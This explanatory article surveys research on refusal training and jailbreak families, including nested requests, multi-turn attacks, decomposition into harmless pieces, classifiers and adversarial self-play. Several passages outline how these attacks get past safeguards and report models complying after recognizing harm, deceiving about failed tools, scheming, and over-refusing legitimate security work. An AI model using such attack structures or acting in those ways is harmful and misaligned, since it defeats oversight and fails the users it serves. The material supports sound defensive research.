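# Why Some Attacks on Language Models Resist Refusal Training

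## What refusal training does and what it means to resist it

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, including a lot of material the developer would not want it to repeat on request. Refusal training is a later stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers show it such requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing them. People who still want the help look for ways around the refusal, which security researchers call jailbreaks. Jailbreaks that share one structure, whatever their wording or topic, form an attack family.

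Some of these families lose most of their effectiveness once the refusal examples are varied enough. Others keep working, notably attacks that nest a harmful task inside a harmless one, spread it over a conversation, or split it into requests that each look harmless. A family resists refusal training if its attacks still succeed after developers have added many varied examples without making the model refuse legitimate questions.

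### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts $x$ with desired responses $y$ and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make those responses more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

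Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the next token (a word or part of one), and the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ mixes ordinary questions and answers with harmful prompts and refusals. The formula has no term for harm. The model learns to refuse because a refusal is the likely continuation of prompts that resemble the harmful ones in $\mathcal{D}$. Citing 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, the paper reports that when refusal pairs make up about 5% of the data, that is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

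Models learn to refuse easily, but what they learn may be shallow. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 harmful and 2,500 helpful instructions. The model handled plainly worded harmful requests well but did badly against four kinds of attack that were not in its training data. The researchers then sampled up to 128 answers to each attack instead of one and counted only the best. Attack success fell by 60% on average, and they conclude that the model already had the relevant knowledge but training on bare refusals had failed to bring it out. That conclusion is a little generous, because a model that randomly refused an attack 5% of the time would produce at least one refusal in 128 tries more than 99% of the time. The result does show that the model can refuse these attacks.

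Reinforcement learning trains the model with scores instead of example answers. The model writes a response, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In refusal training, the score depends on whether the model refused when it should have. OpenAI used this approach for its o3 model. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the approach as a yes-or-no decision about the prompt. They gave o3 two requests for the same technical figures. It answered the one phrased as a neutral calculation and refused the blunter one.

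Their alternative, which OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, scores the output with a reward $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, each between 0 and 1. A severe violation sets $s$ to zero, which makes the whole reward zero, while an unhelpful refusal earns little because $h$ is low. In a controlled comparison, this method improved safety on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. The graders still read only one prompt and one final response, so a harm that appears only when somebody combines several answers would lower neither $h$ nor $s$.

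In adversarial training, developers find prompts that successfully attack the model, reward it for resisting them, and repeat. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example. An attacker model receives a goal and a scenario, tries out attacks on a defender model, and submits its best one. The attacker earns reward if the attack works, and the defender earns reward if it resists and finishes its original task. Training then updates both models. Developers generate new attacks during training because fixed collections of attacks are small, and models overfit to the patterns in them.

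The results are strong for the kinds of attack covered in training. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one difficult class of attack, against 5.2% for the earlier GPT-5.1. On attacks and scenarios that the developers kept out of training and used only for testing, its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. These figures concern prompt injection, in which planted text tries to override the instructions of a developer or user. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red has so far had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, which refusal training is meant to stop.

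Refusal training therefore varies in method as well as amount. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three methods on three models: supervised examples, supervised examples with written-out reasoning, and preference optimization, which trains a model to favour better responses over worse ones. The method, as well as the data, changed how the model computed a refusal internally. No method combined refusals spread across many components, no loss of general ability, and easy correction with small edits.

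### What each safeguard sees

Many services also run classifiers, separate models that only decide whether an exchange may go ahead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built. The input classifier reads the prompt, and the output classifier reads the answer as the language model writes it. At each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

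The output classifier in that design never reads the prompt, so it can miss an answer whose meaning depends on the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. Human testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to a system of the older type and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, though two weaknesses are too few for a reliable comparison. The new system also cost about 50% more to run.

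| Component | What it reads when it decides | What it cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-trained model | The conversation so far and its own answer as it writes | Other conversations |
| Input classifier | The request, plus any earlier turns the service passes on | The answer, other conversations |
| Output classifier | The answer so far | The request, other conversations |
| Exchange classifier | The request and the answer so far | Other conversations |

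A per-request classifier is any rule, inside or outside the model, that decides based only on the current request. Examples include an input classifier that receives only the newest message and a refusal-trained model deciding whether to begin answering the first message of a new conversation. The table does not show what the user does with an answer afterwards.

### Attack success and benign refusals

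Two rates describe how well a safeguard works. The attack success rate is the share of attempted harmful tasks that an attack completes. The benign refusal rate, which many papers call over-refusal, is the share of legitimate requests that the safeguard refuses. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%, but it is useless because its benign refusal rate is 100%.

Fine-tuning a model only on refusals can make it refuse almost everything. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) did this as a baseline for their own method, fine-tuning six models in five subject areas on about 700 harmful prompts each, all paired with refusals. The resulting models refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of benign ones. All of them would have passed an acceptance test made up only of harmful prompts. Anthropic had a milder version of the problem with a prototype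 that Sharma and colleagues tested against human attackers, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, built to block chemical-weapons information, cut jailbreak success from 86% to under 5% in automated tests and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for their final system.

How often a model obeys harmful instructions is also a poor guide to how often it refuses harmless ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models and found almost no correlation between the two rates (a rank correlation of −0.10). Among the seven Claude models, however, the correlation was −0.89, meaning that those that obeyed fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones. Seven is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that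 more cautious models from the same developer refuse more harmless instructions, and that differences between developers hide this tradeoff.

Each rate also depends on how it is measured. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt works, so the rate rises with the number of attempts. Sharma and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. On a sample of their testers' prompts, even a model with no safety training gave answers that detailed only about 16% of the time, probably because the testers had changed the questions so much to get them past the safeguards. Ordinary safety training lowered the figure to 14%, which would look like a success for the training if there were no unguarded model to compare it with.

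The sensitivity to wording that made o3 refuse one of two equivalent requests also leads models to refuse legitimate users. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found consistently more refusals on 200 safe prompts containing sensitive words than on 1,000 everyday queries. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition and found that models refused 12.2% of them. Models refused prompts with words such as "exploit" 2.7 times as often as equivalent prompts without them.

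The remedy is to report both rates together, so that readers can see whether extra safety comes with more refusals of benign requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 does this for single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. With the system prompt used on Claude.ai, it gave harmless responses to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of benign ones.

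### Three structures

Suppose that Ana suspects her friends are planning a surprise party for her on Saturday, and wants to find out without asking.

She could hide the question inside another task, such as asking a friend to help tidy a shared calendar that includes Saturday. This is a nested request, meaning a single request with the real task embedded in a harmless-looking one. That one message contains everything the friend needs to see through it, if he reads it carefully enough.

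Ana could also chat with one friend for a while, moving from the weather to restaurants to who is busy at the weekend. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker similarly pursues an aim over several turns of one conversation. No single question reveals Ana's aim, but a friend who remembers the earlier ones may notice it. Anthropic tests for this with simulated users who follow a written persona and set of aims, and grades whether the model behaved appropriately throughout the conversation.

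Or she could ask a baker whether Saturday is busy, a neighbour whether he has lent out his folding chairs, and a cousin whether she is in town. This is decomposition, which means splitting a task into individually acceptable requests, called pieces, and combining the answers. Ana learns the secret only when she puts the answers together. If the secret were dangerous, the result would be composed harm, which comes from the combination and not from any single answer. The baker did nothing wrong, and the next customer may ask the same question about her own birthday. Decomposition also occurs in practice. According to Anthropic, one outside team testing Fable 5.1's safeguards reported 11 possible breaches, 10 of which relied on individually permitted requests. Six of those 10 came to nothing, and the other four needed a second model's help.

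### Why a trained classifier can keep failing

Statistical learning theory offers a way to sort these failures. Let $R(f)$ be the error rate of a decision rule $f$ on the requests it will actually meet. Write $\hat{f}$ for the rule that training produced, $f_{\mathcal{F}}$ for the best rule the model could carry out with the computation it has, and $R^*$ for the lowest error that any rule could reach from the same input. Then

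$$R(\hat{f}) = \underbrace{R(\hat{f}) - R(f_{\mathcal{F}})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal{F}}) - R^*}_{\text{limits of the model}} + \underbrace{R^*}_{\text{Bayes error}}$$

Estimation error is large when the training examples do not cover the case. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained a simple probe to tell harmful prompts from benign ones by reading a model's internal activity. On closely matched pairs, it ranked harmful prompts above benign ones essentially every time. On the hardest category of another test set, which was kept out of training, it did so 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the drop may be because the category is inherently hard, but adding training examples from that category is the obvious thing to try.

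The model's limits matter when the input contains everything the classifier needs but the classifier cannot work out what it means. The classifier may be too small, or it may have to decide before it has done enough computation. More examples of the same kind help little in this case. A stronger model or more reasoning before the decision may help. Wang and colleagues got better results on unseen attacks by training their model to reason step by step first.

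Bayes error is the error that no classifier can avoid because the input does not contain the deciding fact. If $\eta(x)$ is the probability that a request with the text $x$ is harmful, then $R^* = \mathbb{E}[\min(\eta(x), 1-\eta(x))]$, which is above zero whenever the same text is sometimes harmful and sometimes not. A service can move its threshold to trade one kind of mistake for the other, but it cannot eliminate both without more information. The output classifier that never saw the prompt had this problem, and Cunningham and colleagues got better results by giving the classifier more context. They used their standard input classifier for this, with no special training. It was a larger model than the old output classifier, so the added context may not explain all of the improvement.

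A well-known bound on error under changed conditions, which Wang and colleagues apply to jailbreaks, divides things differently:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

Error on unseen attacks is at most the sum of three terms: the error on the training data, the distance between the model's representations of the training prompts and of the unseen attacks, and $\lambda$, the error of the best single rule on both sets together. Wider training data can shrink the first two terms. But $\lambda$ is large both when the model is too weak and when the deciding fact is missing from the input, so a developer cannot tell from the bound whether to use a better model or give the classifier more information.

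Researchers can run experiments on one attack family at a time to help separate the causes. They can first add training examples from the family and check whether new attacks succeed less often while the refusal rate on benign requests stays the same. If so, the problem was coverage, the only one of the three causes that more examples of the same kind will fix. If not, they can test whether a stronger model or more reasoning helps on the same input. They can then ask whether a careful expert with unlimited time, reading only what the classifier reads, could tell the harmful request from a legitimate one. If the expert could not, the input lacks a necessary fact, which has to come from elsewhere, such as the answer, the earlier turns or other conversations. An attack family can resist training for several of these reasons at once, and the reasons can differ between components, since an exchange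 classifier may see the information that an output classifier lacks.

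## What more varied refusal examples fix

Several research groups have run the first of these experiments, adding attack examples to the training data and then counting how many new attacks still succeed. For many families of attack, most of the problem is that the training data contained too few similar examples. How much the added examples help against new attacks depends on how much those attacks differ from the ones in training.

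### Learning from one example of each attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could block a kind of jailbreak after seeing it only once. They trained an input classifier to screen requests to GPT-4o and two small open models, without changing how the models themselves refused. They used six attack strategies. One has a second language model revise a request until it succeeds, and another nests the request in a harmless-looking task. The others ask the model to loosen its rules, fill the prompt with examples of compliance, approach the topic gradually over a conversation, or write the request in code.

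One example per strategy is too little to train on, so the researchers had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each example, keeping the strategy but changing the harmful topic. They fine-tuned the classifier on these imitations and an equal number of ordinary user queries. Attack success then fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same form and by 93.6% on variants that the classifier had never seen, such as a request in a different code or inside a different kind of document.

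The variety of the imitations mattered, not just their number. About 1.3% of attacks succeeded against a classifier trained on the full set of imitations, compared with about 12% against one trained on the same number of copies of the one observed attack. Copies of a single attack probably don't give the classifier enough information to identify which features matter. Across many imitations, the topic and wording change while the structure stays the same, so the classifier learns the structure. The quality of the imitations mattered less. Replacing the weakest imitating model with the strongest cut the remaining attack success by about 40%, though the models in between did not show a steady improvement.

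The researchers also tried blocking attacks with text-matching rules. These worked well on familiar attacks, cutting the attacks' success more than 15-fold after one example, but did much worse on variants. The rules match particular strings, so an attacker can get past them by changing the strings and keeping the structure.

All these figures are averages over the six strategies, and Peng and colleagues break them down by strategy only in a chart. If the strategies count equally, no single one could succeed more than about 8% of the time (six times 1.3%), even if it accounted for every remaining success. Training data therefore did help against the nested and multi-turn attacks in this study, at least in the forms the researchers tested. For the multi-turn strategy, the training examples were whole conversations, so the classifier could learn from the earlier turns as well as the last message.

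It is less clear what the classifier learned to block. Peng and colleagues set its threshold so that it refused no more of its training queries than before, and they found only a small rise in refusals on a separate sample of real ChatGPT queries. But people rarely send ordinary questions in code or inside another document, so a classifier that blocked everything in those formats would still do well on both tests. Many of the imitations also failed to reproduce the intended attack faithfully, which makes it more plausible that the classifier relied partly on format. A better test would use legitimate requests in the same formats as the attacks.

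### Unseen variants and unseen families

The 15-fold result applies to unseen variants, not unseen families. Let $h$ be a harmful request and $t$ a way of disguising it, so the model receives $x = t(h)$. A family is a set $T$ of disguises with the same structure. Peng and colleagues tested new requests in familiar disguises and new disguises from familiar families. They did not test disguises from a family with no examples in the training data.

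If Ana's friends have learned to notice questions about Saturday hidden in a shared calendar, a question hidden in a seating plan is an unseen variant of the same trick. Asking the baker, the neighbour and the cousin separately is from an unseen family of tricks, and practice with calendars will not help her friends notice it.

Some defences carry over to families of attacks they weren't trained on. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects a few of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and strengthens or weakens them. When trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding two attack families to the training data, human-written jailbreak templates and strings of text found by automated search, raised the average to only 96.58%. Both versions accepted about 98% of benign prompts and had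 an over-refusal rate of about 10%.

The extra attack families may have added so little because they leave the harmful request readable. An automated search produces a string that goes before or after the request, and a template usually surrounds the request with other text. A defence that responds to the request itself may work even if it hasn't seen the added text before.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an even cleaner result for attacks that try to make a model reveal its system prompt. The researchers trained a detector four times, each time leaving out one of four attack families and testing on it. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of the attacks from the missing family, with no false alarms. But all four families pursue the same goal, so the detector could learn to recognize a request for the system prompt regardless of how the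 attacker produced it. Harmful requests have many different goals, so the result may not carry over to them. The benign prompts in the test also came from the same pool as those in training, which may have kept false alarms low.

Refusal training has a weaker record. Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of 800 and 5,000 plainly worded harmful requests and tested them on four held-out families. The table gives attack success rates in percent for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

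| Attack | 8B, 800 requests | 8B, 5,000 requests | 70B, 800 requests | 70B, 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 7.5 | 3.5 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| Collected jailbreak prompts | 31.5 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| Cipher framing | 50.0 | 58.0 | 96.5 | 94.5 |
| Grammatical rewording | 66.0 | 50.0 | 69.0 | 40.0 |
| Persuasion | 84.0 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 72.0 |

With the larger set, both models got better at refusing plain requests. On the held-out families, attack success fell in four of the eight comparisons and rose in the other four. The larger set also contained twelve times as many helpful examples, which lowered the share of harmful ones from about 24% to 14%. This may explain some of the increases in attack success. Even so, adding thousands of plain requests on more varied topics, without any new disguises, did not reliably protect either model against disguised requests.

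### Knowledge that the model does not use

A model may fail on an unfamiliar attack because it lacks the knowledge to recognize the harm, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. Wang and colleagues designed their repeated-sampling test to find out which. Occasional random refusals could also explain the 60% drop they found, so it is more informative to look at how attack success falls as the number of samples grows.

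Suppose the model refuses a given attack with probability $p$ on each independent try. The share of attacks that it never refuses in $N$ tries is then the average of $(1-p)^N$ over all attacks. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger set, persuasion attacks succeeded 92% of the time when the model gave its single most likely answer. When the model was sampled 8 times per attack, 64% of the attacks drew no refusals, and with 64 samples, 32% drew none. If the model had refused every attack with probability 8%, fewer than 1% would have drawn no refusals in 64 tries. Its chance of refusing must therefore vary a lot between attacks, and for about a third of them it must be very low. The model could refuse the rest but usually did not. Sampling cannot show whether the model lacks the knowledge it needs to refuse the remaining third or has that knowledge but very rarely uses it.

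To get models to use their existing knowledge, Wang and colleagues trained them to reason before answering. GPT-4o wrote step-by-step reasoning about each harmful request, following guidelines to explore several lines of thought and score its own reasoning for safety. Other models filtered out answers that did not refuse and reasoning that did not follow the guidelines. The researchers then removed the guidelines from the prompts and trained on the remaining examples, so that the model would learn to reason this way without instructions.

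On the larger dataset, this lowered the success rate of attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model from 45.5% to 4% for collected jailbreak prompts, from 58% to 0% for cipher framing, from 50% to 17% for grammatical rewording, and from 92% to 44% for persuasion. The training data still contained no examples of these attacks, but the model learned to give a different kind of response.

The researchers also added the parts of the method one at a time, using the smaller dataset. Reasoning alone cut the success rate of cipher framing from 50% to 2.5%, but barely changed the rate for collected jailbreak prompts (31.5% to 30%). In one example, the model noted that a request was harmful and then answered it anyway. Having the model reflect on its reasoning and score it lowered the rate for the collected prompts to 11%, and making the final answer depend on the score lowered it to 4.5%. The main obstacle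 with cipher framing was therefore recognizing the harm, while with the collected prompts it was refusing after the harm had been recognized.

The automated revision attack that Peng and colleagues also used was harder to stop. It succeeded 96% of the time against the refusal-trained 8-billion-parameter model and 68% against the reasoning one. Most of the successful attacks relied on invented roles or scenarios, so the researchers added a guideline about these to the prompt. Success against the reasoning model fell to 14%, while the refusal-trained model did no better than before. The reasoning model could evidently use the guideline, but the researchers had written it after looking at successful attacks, so this was no longer a test on a held-out family.

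Methods other than reasoning can also improve on refusal training. Two methods that change a model's internal representations cut the success rate of persuasion attacks to 4% and 2%, compared with 26% for reasoning, starting from the same model. Wang and colleagues measured helpfulness mainly with coding, mathematics and tool-use problems, which are a poor test of whether a model refuses legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

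### Training against an attacker that keeps changing

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful for training as the defender learns to resist them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes training one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to make them harder to recognize, or benign requests to make them look suspicious, and the defender answers the rewritten requests. A separate judge model labels whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the defender refused. The game between attacker and defender is zero-sum.

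They support this approach with a theorem about a simplified version of the game. Let $r(y, \pi_D)$ be the defender's reward when it follows strategy $\pi_D$ and receives prompt $y$, with negative values for unsafe answers and zero for a plain refusal. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The defender could always refuse and earn zero, so its expected reward $V$ at equilibrium is at least zero. The attacker cannot push the reward below $V$ by switching to another prompt. Therefore, for every prompt $y$,

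$$r(y, \pi_D^*) \ge V \ge 0.$$

A defender at equilibrium would give a safe answer to every prompt. But training may never reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the reward model scores the answer as safe, based on a single prompt and answer.

In practice, self-play helped but fell far short of the guarantee. Liu and colleagues compared it with training on a fixed set of attacks, adding the same examples of ordinary conversation to both. On one set of adversarial prompts, attack success was 24.0% after self-play and 43.2% after training on fixed attacks. On another, the rates were 13.8% and 25.1%. Defenders trained on fixed attacks soon blocked almost all of those attacks, but this did not improve their benchmark results. Self-play also produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse by one measure than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, which drifted towards a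 few repeated patterns.

Some of the extra safety came with more refusals of benign prompts. On benign prompts designed to look adversarial, the self-play model complied 80.6% of the time and the comparison model 89.4%. Self-play without private reasoning gave the lowest attack success rate, 6.2% on the first set of adversarial prompts, but that model complied with only 47% of the benign ones. All the experiments used single exchanges.

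OpenAI's GPT-Red uses self-play on a far larger scale, with about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of an OpenAI production model. It mainly targets prompt injection, so it is only indirect evidence about refusal training. The attacker may change only what an outsider could plausibly control, such as the text of one web page, and it gets no reward for an attack that breaks the rules of the scenario.

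When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against only one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They switched to a population of defenders with different weaknesses, which rewarded the attacker for working out what each was vulnerable to. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI finished training the attacker, GPT-Red, before using it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 learned from an attacker that had already practised on many other models.

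In one test, the developers ranked a set of attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out of training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and everything involving agentic coding, in which a model works on software by itself. These tests vary the strength and setting of the attack more than its basic structure. Resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, as noted earlier.

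Results were better in more familiar settings. GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself rather than in outside material such as a web page. When the developers recreated the scenarios of a 2025 public competition and let GPT-Red write new attacks for them, fewer than 4% succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack people had written for the competition, but those attacks predated the model, so their writers could not adapt them to it. Wallace and colleagues found no loss of ordinary capabilities and say the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

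Prompt injection suits this kind of training. OpenAI's models receive labels showing whether text came from the developer, the user or a tool, which help them tell an injected instruction from a real one. A web page has no authority to override the user, however persuasive its text. It is also often easy to check whether an attack worked. In some scenarios the defender has to keep a number secret, and a program looks for that number in the answer. Jailbreaks that seek forbidden content are harder to score, because a grader has to judge how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one. GPT-Red's training included some of these jailbreaks, a few of them over several turns, and Wallace and colleagues plan to add more, including more multi-turn ones.

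### When other kinds of failure help

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on enough different failures helps guard models catch new ones. Guard models read a conversation and judge whether it is safe. Most of the test cases involve misbehaviour by the assistant, such as lying about a failed operation, rather than the refusal of harmful requests. But jailbreaks are one of the seven kinds of failure left out of the basic training set, so the study also tests jailbreaks as a held-out category.

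With a threshold that flagged 1% of safe conversations, a 9-billion-parameter guard caught 90.8% of the unsafe conversations that resembled its training data, but only 46.3% of the jailbreaks. The researchers then trained separate guards, each with one other kind of failure added to the training data, and counted a case as caught if any of them flagged it. They also trained a single guard with all six other kinds added. If the single guard did better than the separate ones combined, the variety itself must have helped, beyond any similarity between two particular kinds of failure. The table shows the percentage of cases caught.

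| Held-out failure | Basic training | Any of six guards, one extra kind each | One guard, all six extra kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Secret use of tools | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |

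Variety helped a lot with scheming, in which the assistant reasons about a hidden harmful goal, and with secret use of tools. The two methods gave similar results for most other failures, and Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone. But the comparison somewhat understates how well the single guard did, because it could flag at most 1% of safe conversations, while the six separate guards could each flag 1%, or up to 6% together.

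For jailbreaks, the single guard can also be compared with the guard that had only basic training, since both had the same limit on false alarms. The researchers tested six models of different sizes. With the other failures added to training, five of them caught between 11 and 31 percentage points more of the jailbreaks, and the sixth was almost unchanged. The models hardly improved at detecting insecure code. Even the best caught only about 10% of cases, perhaps because learning to spot lies and flattery does not teach a model to find a security flaw in a program.

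Feng and colleagues also tried flagging conversations that looked unlike the training data, whether or not they looked harmful. Combining one such detector with the basic guard raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 46.3% to 64.7%, slightly more than training on six other kinds of failure did. But the combination also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's data cut this to 7.6% without reducing the average share of failures caught, so varied benign examples can be as useful as varied attacks. A detector of unusual text would help little against a decomposition attack, however, if the pieces look like everyday questions.

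### What the attacks that yield have in common

Where training worked well in these studies, the defence's input contained enough information to identify the attack. A disguised request $t(h)$ still contains the harmful request $h$ in some form, because otherwise the model could not answer $h$. An injected instruction appears in text whose source the model can see. Better coverage in the training examples, or more reasoning, helps a defence use this information.

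The trainers also had a way to recognize failures. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could identify harmful answers after the model gave them, and their method starts from an attack found this way. Liu and colleagues used a judge model, and Wallace and colleagues used graders and programs. Without a way to find and label successful attacks, the trainers would have had nothing to imitate or reward.

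Decomposition can fail on both counts, because no piece has to contain $h$ and each answer may be acceptable to any judge that sees only that answer. None of Peng and colleagues' six strategies splits a task this way, so we can't tell from their results whether one example, or a thousand imitations of it, would help.

Nested requests contain the whole harmful task in their text, as do many multi-turn attacks if the defence can read the entire conversation. Peng and colleagues' classifier learned to block the versions of both that were in its training data. If new versions get through, either the training examples don't cover them or the defence cannot identify the request in the text.

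## Harmful tasks nested inside one request

Ana asks a friend to write out a clean copy of the shared calendar. She doesn't mention a party, and the friend may notice nothing odd until he reaches Saturday and copies the words "surprise party for Ana". The secret was already in the calendar, but it became explicit only as he copied it.

Nested requests can mislead a language model in the same way, because the outer task looks familiar and harmless. The harmful part may not appear in plain words until the model is partway through the task. By then, a model that decides at the start whether to refuse is already complying.

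### Why the outer task misleads the model

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives two explanations, both from earlier work by Wei and colleagues. First, training rewards a model for being both helpful and safe, so a strong enough appeal to helpfulness can outweigh safety. Second, a model's abilities generalize further than its safety training. It learns to read code and follow complicated instructions from an enormous amount of text, but learns to refuse from far fewer examples. It can therefore understand a nested request that looks nothing like the requests it has learned to refuse.

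*Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the failure to falling for a trick question. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, a model may recommend walking, because people usually walk short distances, and overlook that the car has to get there too. To test whether practice with trick questions helps with disguised harmful requests, the researchers trained three small open models on 72,000 trick questions from a Chinese web forum. They then gave the models ordinary refusal training on 2,500 plainly harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, none of them disguised. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe or borderline answer on a benchmark of disguised requests.

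| Model | As released | Refusal training only | Trick questions, then refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 74% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 65% | 41% |

Refusal training alone did nothing for one model and helped the other two only a little. Adding the trick questions helped all three, but the models also refused 0.8 to 2 percentage points more benign prompts than with refusal training alone. The researchers trained each version only once, and about 1% of the trick questions touched on safety. They also taught the trick questions by a different method, in which a copy of the model with access to the trick guides the one without it, so the method may account for some of the improvement.

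The models' written reasoning suggests that they improved by applying safety rules sooner, rather than by getting better at understanding disguised requests. A judge that did not know which version it was reading checked whether each model had worked out what a disguised request was asking for. The trick questions changed how often the models had done so by no more than 2 points in either direction. But with the trick questions, there was a rise of 14 to 16 points in the share of cases where a safety rule governed the model's reasoning before it began planning a harmful answer. The models had often understood the request and gone ahead anyway, much as Wang, Qin and colleagues found with collected jailbreak prompts. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model computes, but the pattern was the same in all three models.

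Wang, Xu and colleagues also derive a limit on how far this kind of practice carries over. In a simplified linear model, let $\rho$ be the typical size of the change that a disguise makes to a request's surface features, and let $\alpha$ be the angle between that change and the kinds of variation covered in training. The average shift in the model's internal representation is then at most

$$\rho\,(C\cos\alpha + L\sin\alpha).$$

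Better training lowers $C$, but nothing in the training controls the other constant, $L$, which is the model's sensitivity to kinds of variation it was not trained on. $C$ matters most when a disguise resembles the training examples, because the angle is then small, but only $L$ matters when the disguise is entirely unfamiliar, and the training then guarantees nothing. The researchers did not measure these quantities in real models, so the formula explains their results only loosely.

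Some nested requests never state the harm, so the model has to infer it from what the finished work would need to contain. *SafeRedirect* (Pan, Wu and Yao, 2026) tested seven leading models on professional tasks that nobody could complete correctly without producing harmful content. The models produced content with the worst harm score in 71.2% of trials. A general instruction to check for harmful requests lowered that rate to 55.0%. An instruction that described the situation specifically and allowed the model to leave the task unfinished lowered it to 8.0%.

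Both parts of the instruction mattered. Grok 4.1 Fast produced such content in 4.0% of trials with the full version and 49.3% without permission to fail. When the description of the situation was vague, the rate was 90.3%, almost the same as with no defence. The model could evidently recognize these tasks when given a specific description, and pressure to finish the job contributed to the harmful outputs. But a model following the instruction would refuse everyone who asks for such material, including professionals who need it.

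### What a good enough reader could recover

In principle, hiding a task inside another one should not make it any harder to judge. Let $x$ be a nested request and $h$ the harmful task inside it. If the model can recover $h$ by working on $x$, then some procedure $\varphi$ exists with $h = \varphi(x)$. A judge could run $\varphi$ first and then apply its usual rule to the plain task. The lowest error rate that any judge could reach from the nested request is therefore no higher than the lowest it could reach from the plain one:

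$$R^*(x) \le R^*(h).$$

Nesting adds no Bayes error, although a task that is ambiguous when stated plainly is still ambiguous when nested. The argument assumes that $\varphi$ needs only information the judge has and that its running time doesn't matter. Most of the theoretical limits later in this section come from dropping one of these two assumptions.

Some trained models already handle disguised requests well. Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested SInternal, a method that trains a model on examples of safety verification and then rewards it for safe answers and correct reasoning. On the same benchmark, unsafe or borderline answers fell from 77% to 1.45% for the largest of the three models and from 82% to 2.25% for the smallest, with little change in how often they refused benign prompts. The method worked less well on the third model, which still gave such answers 39.7% of the time.

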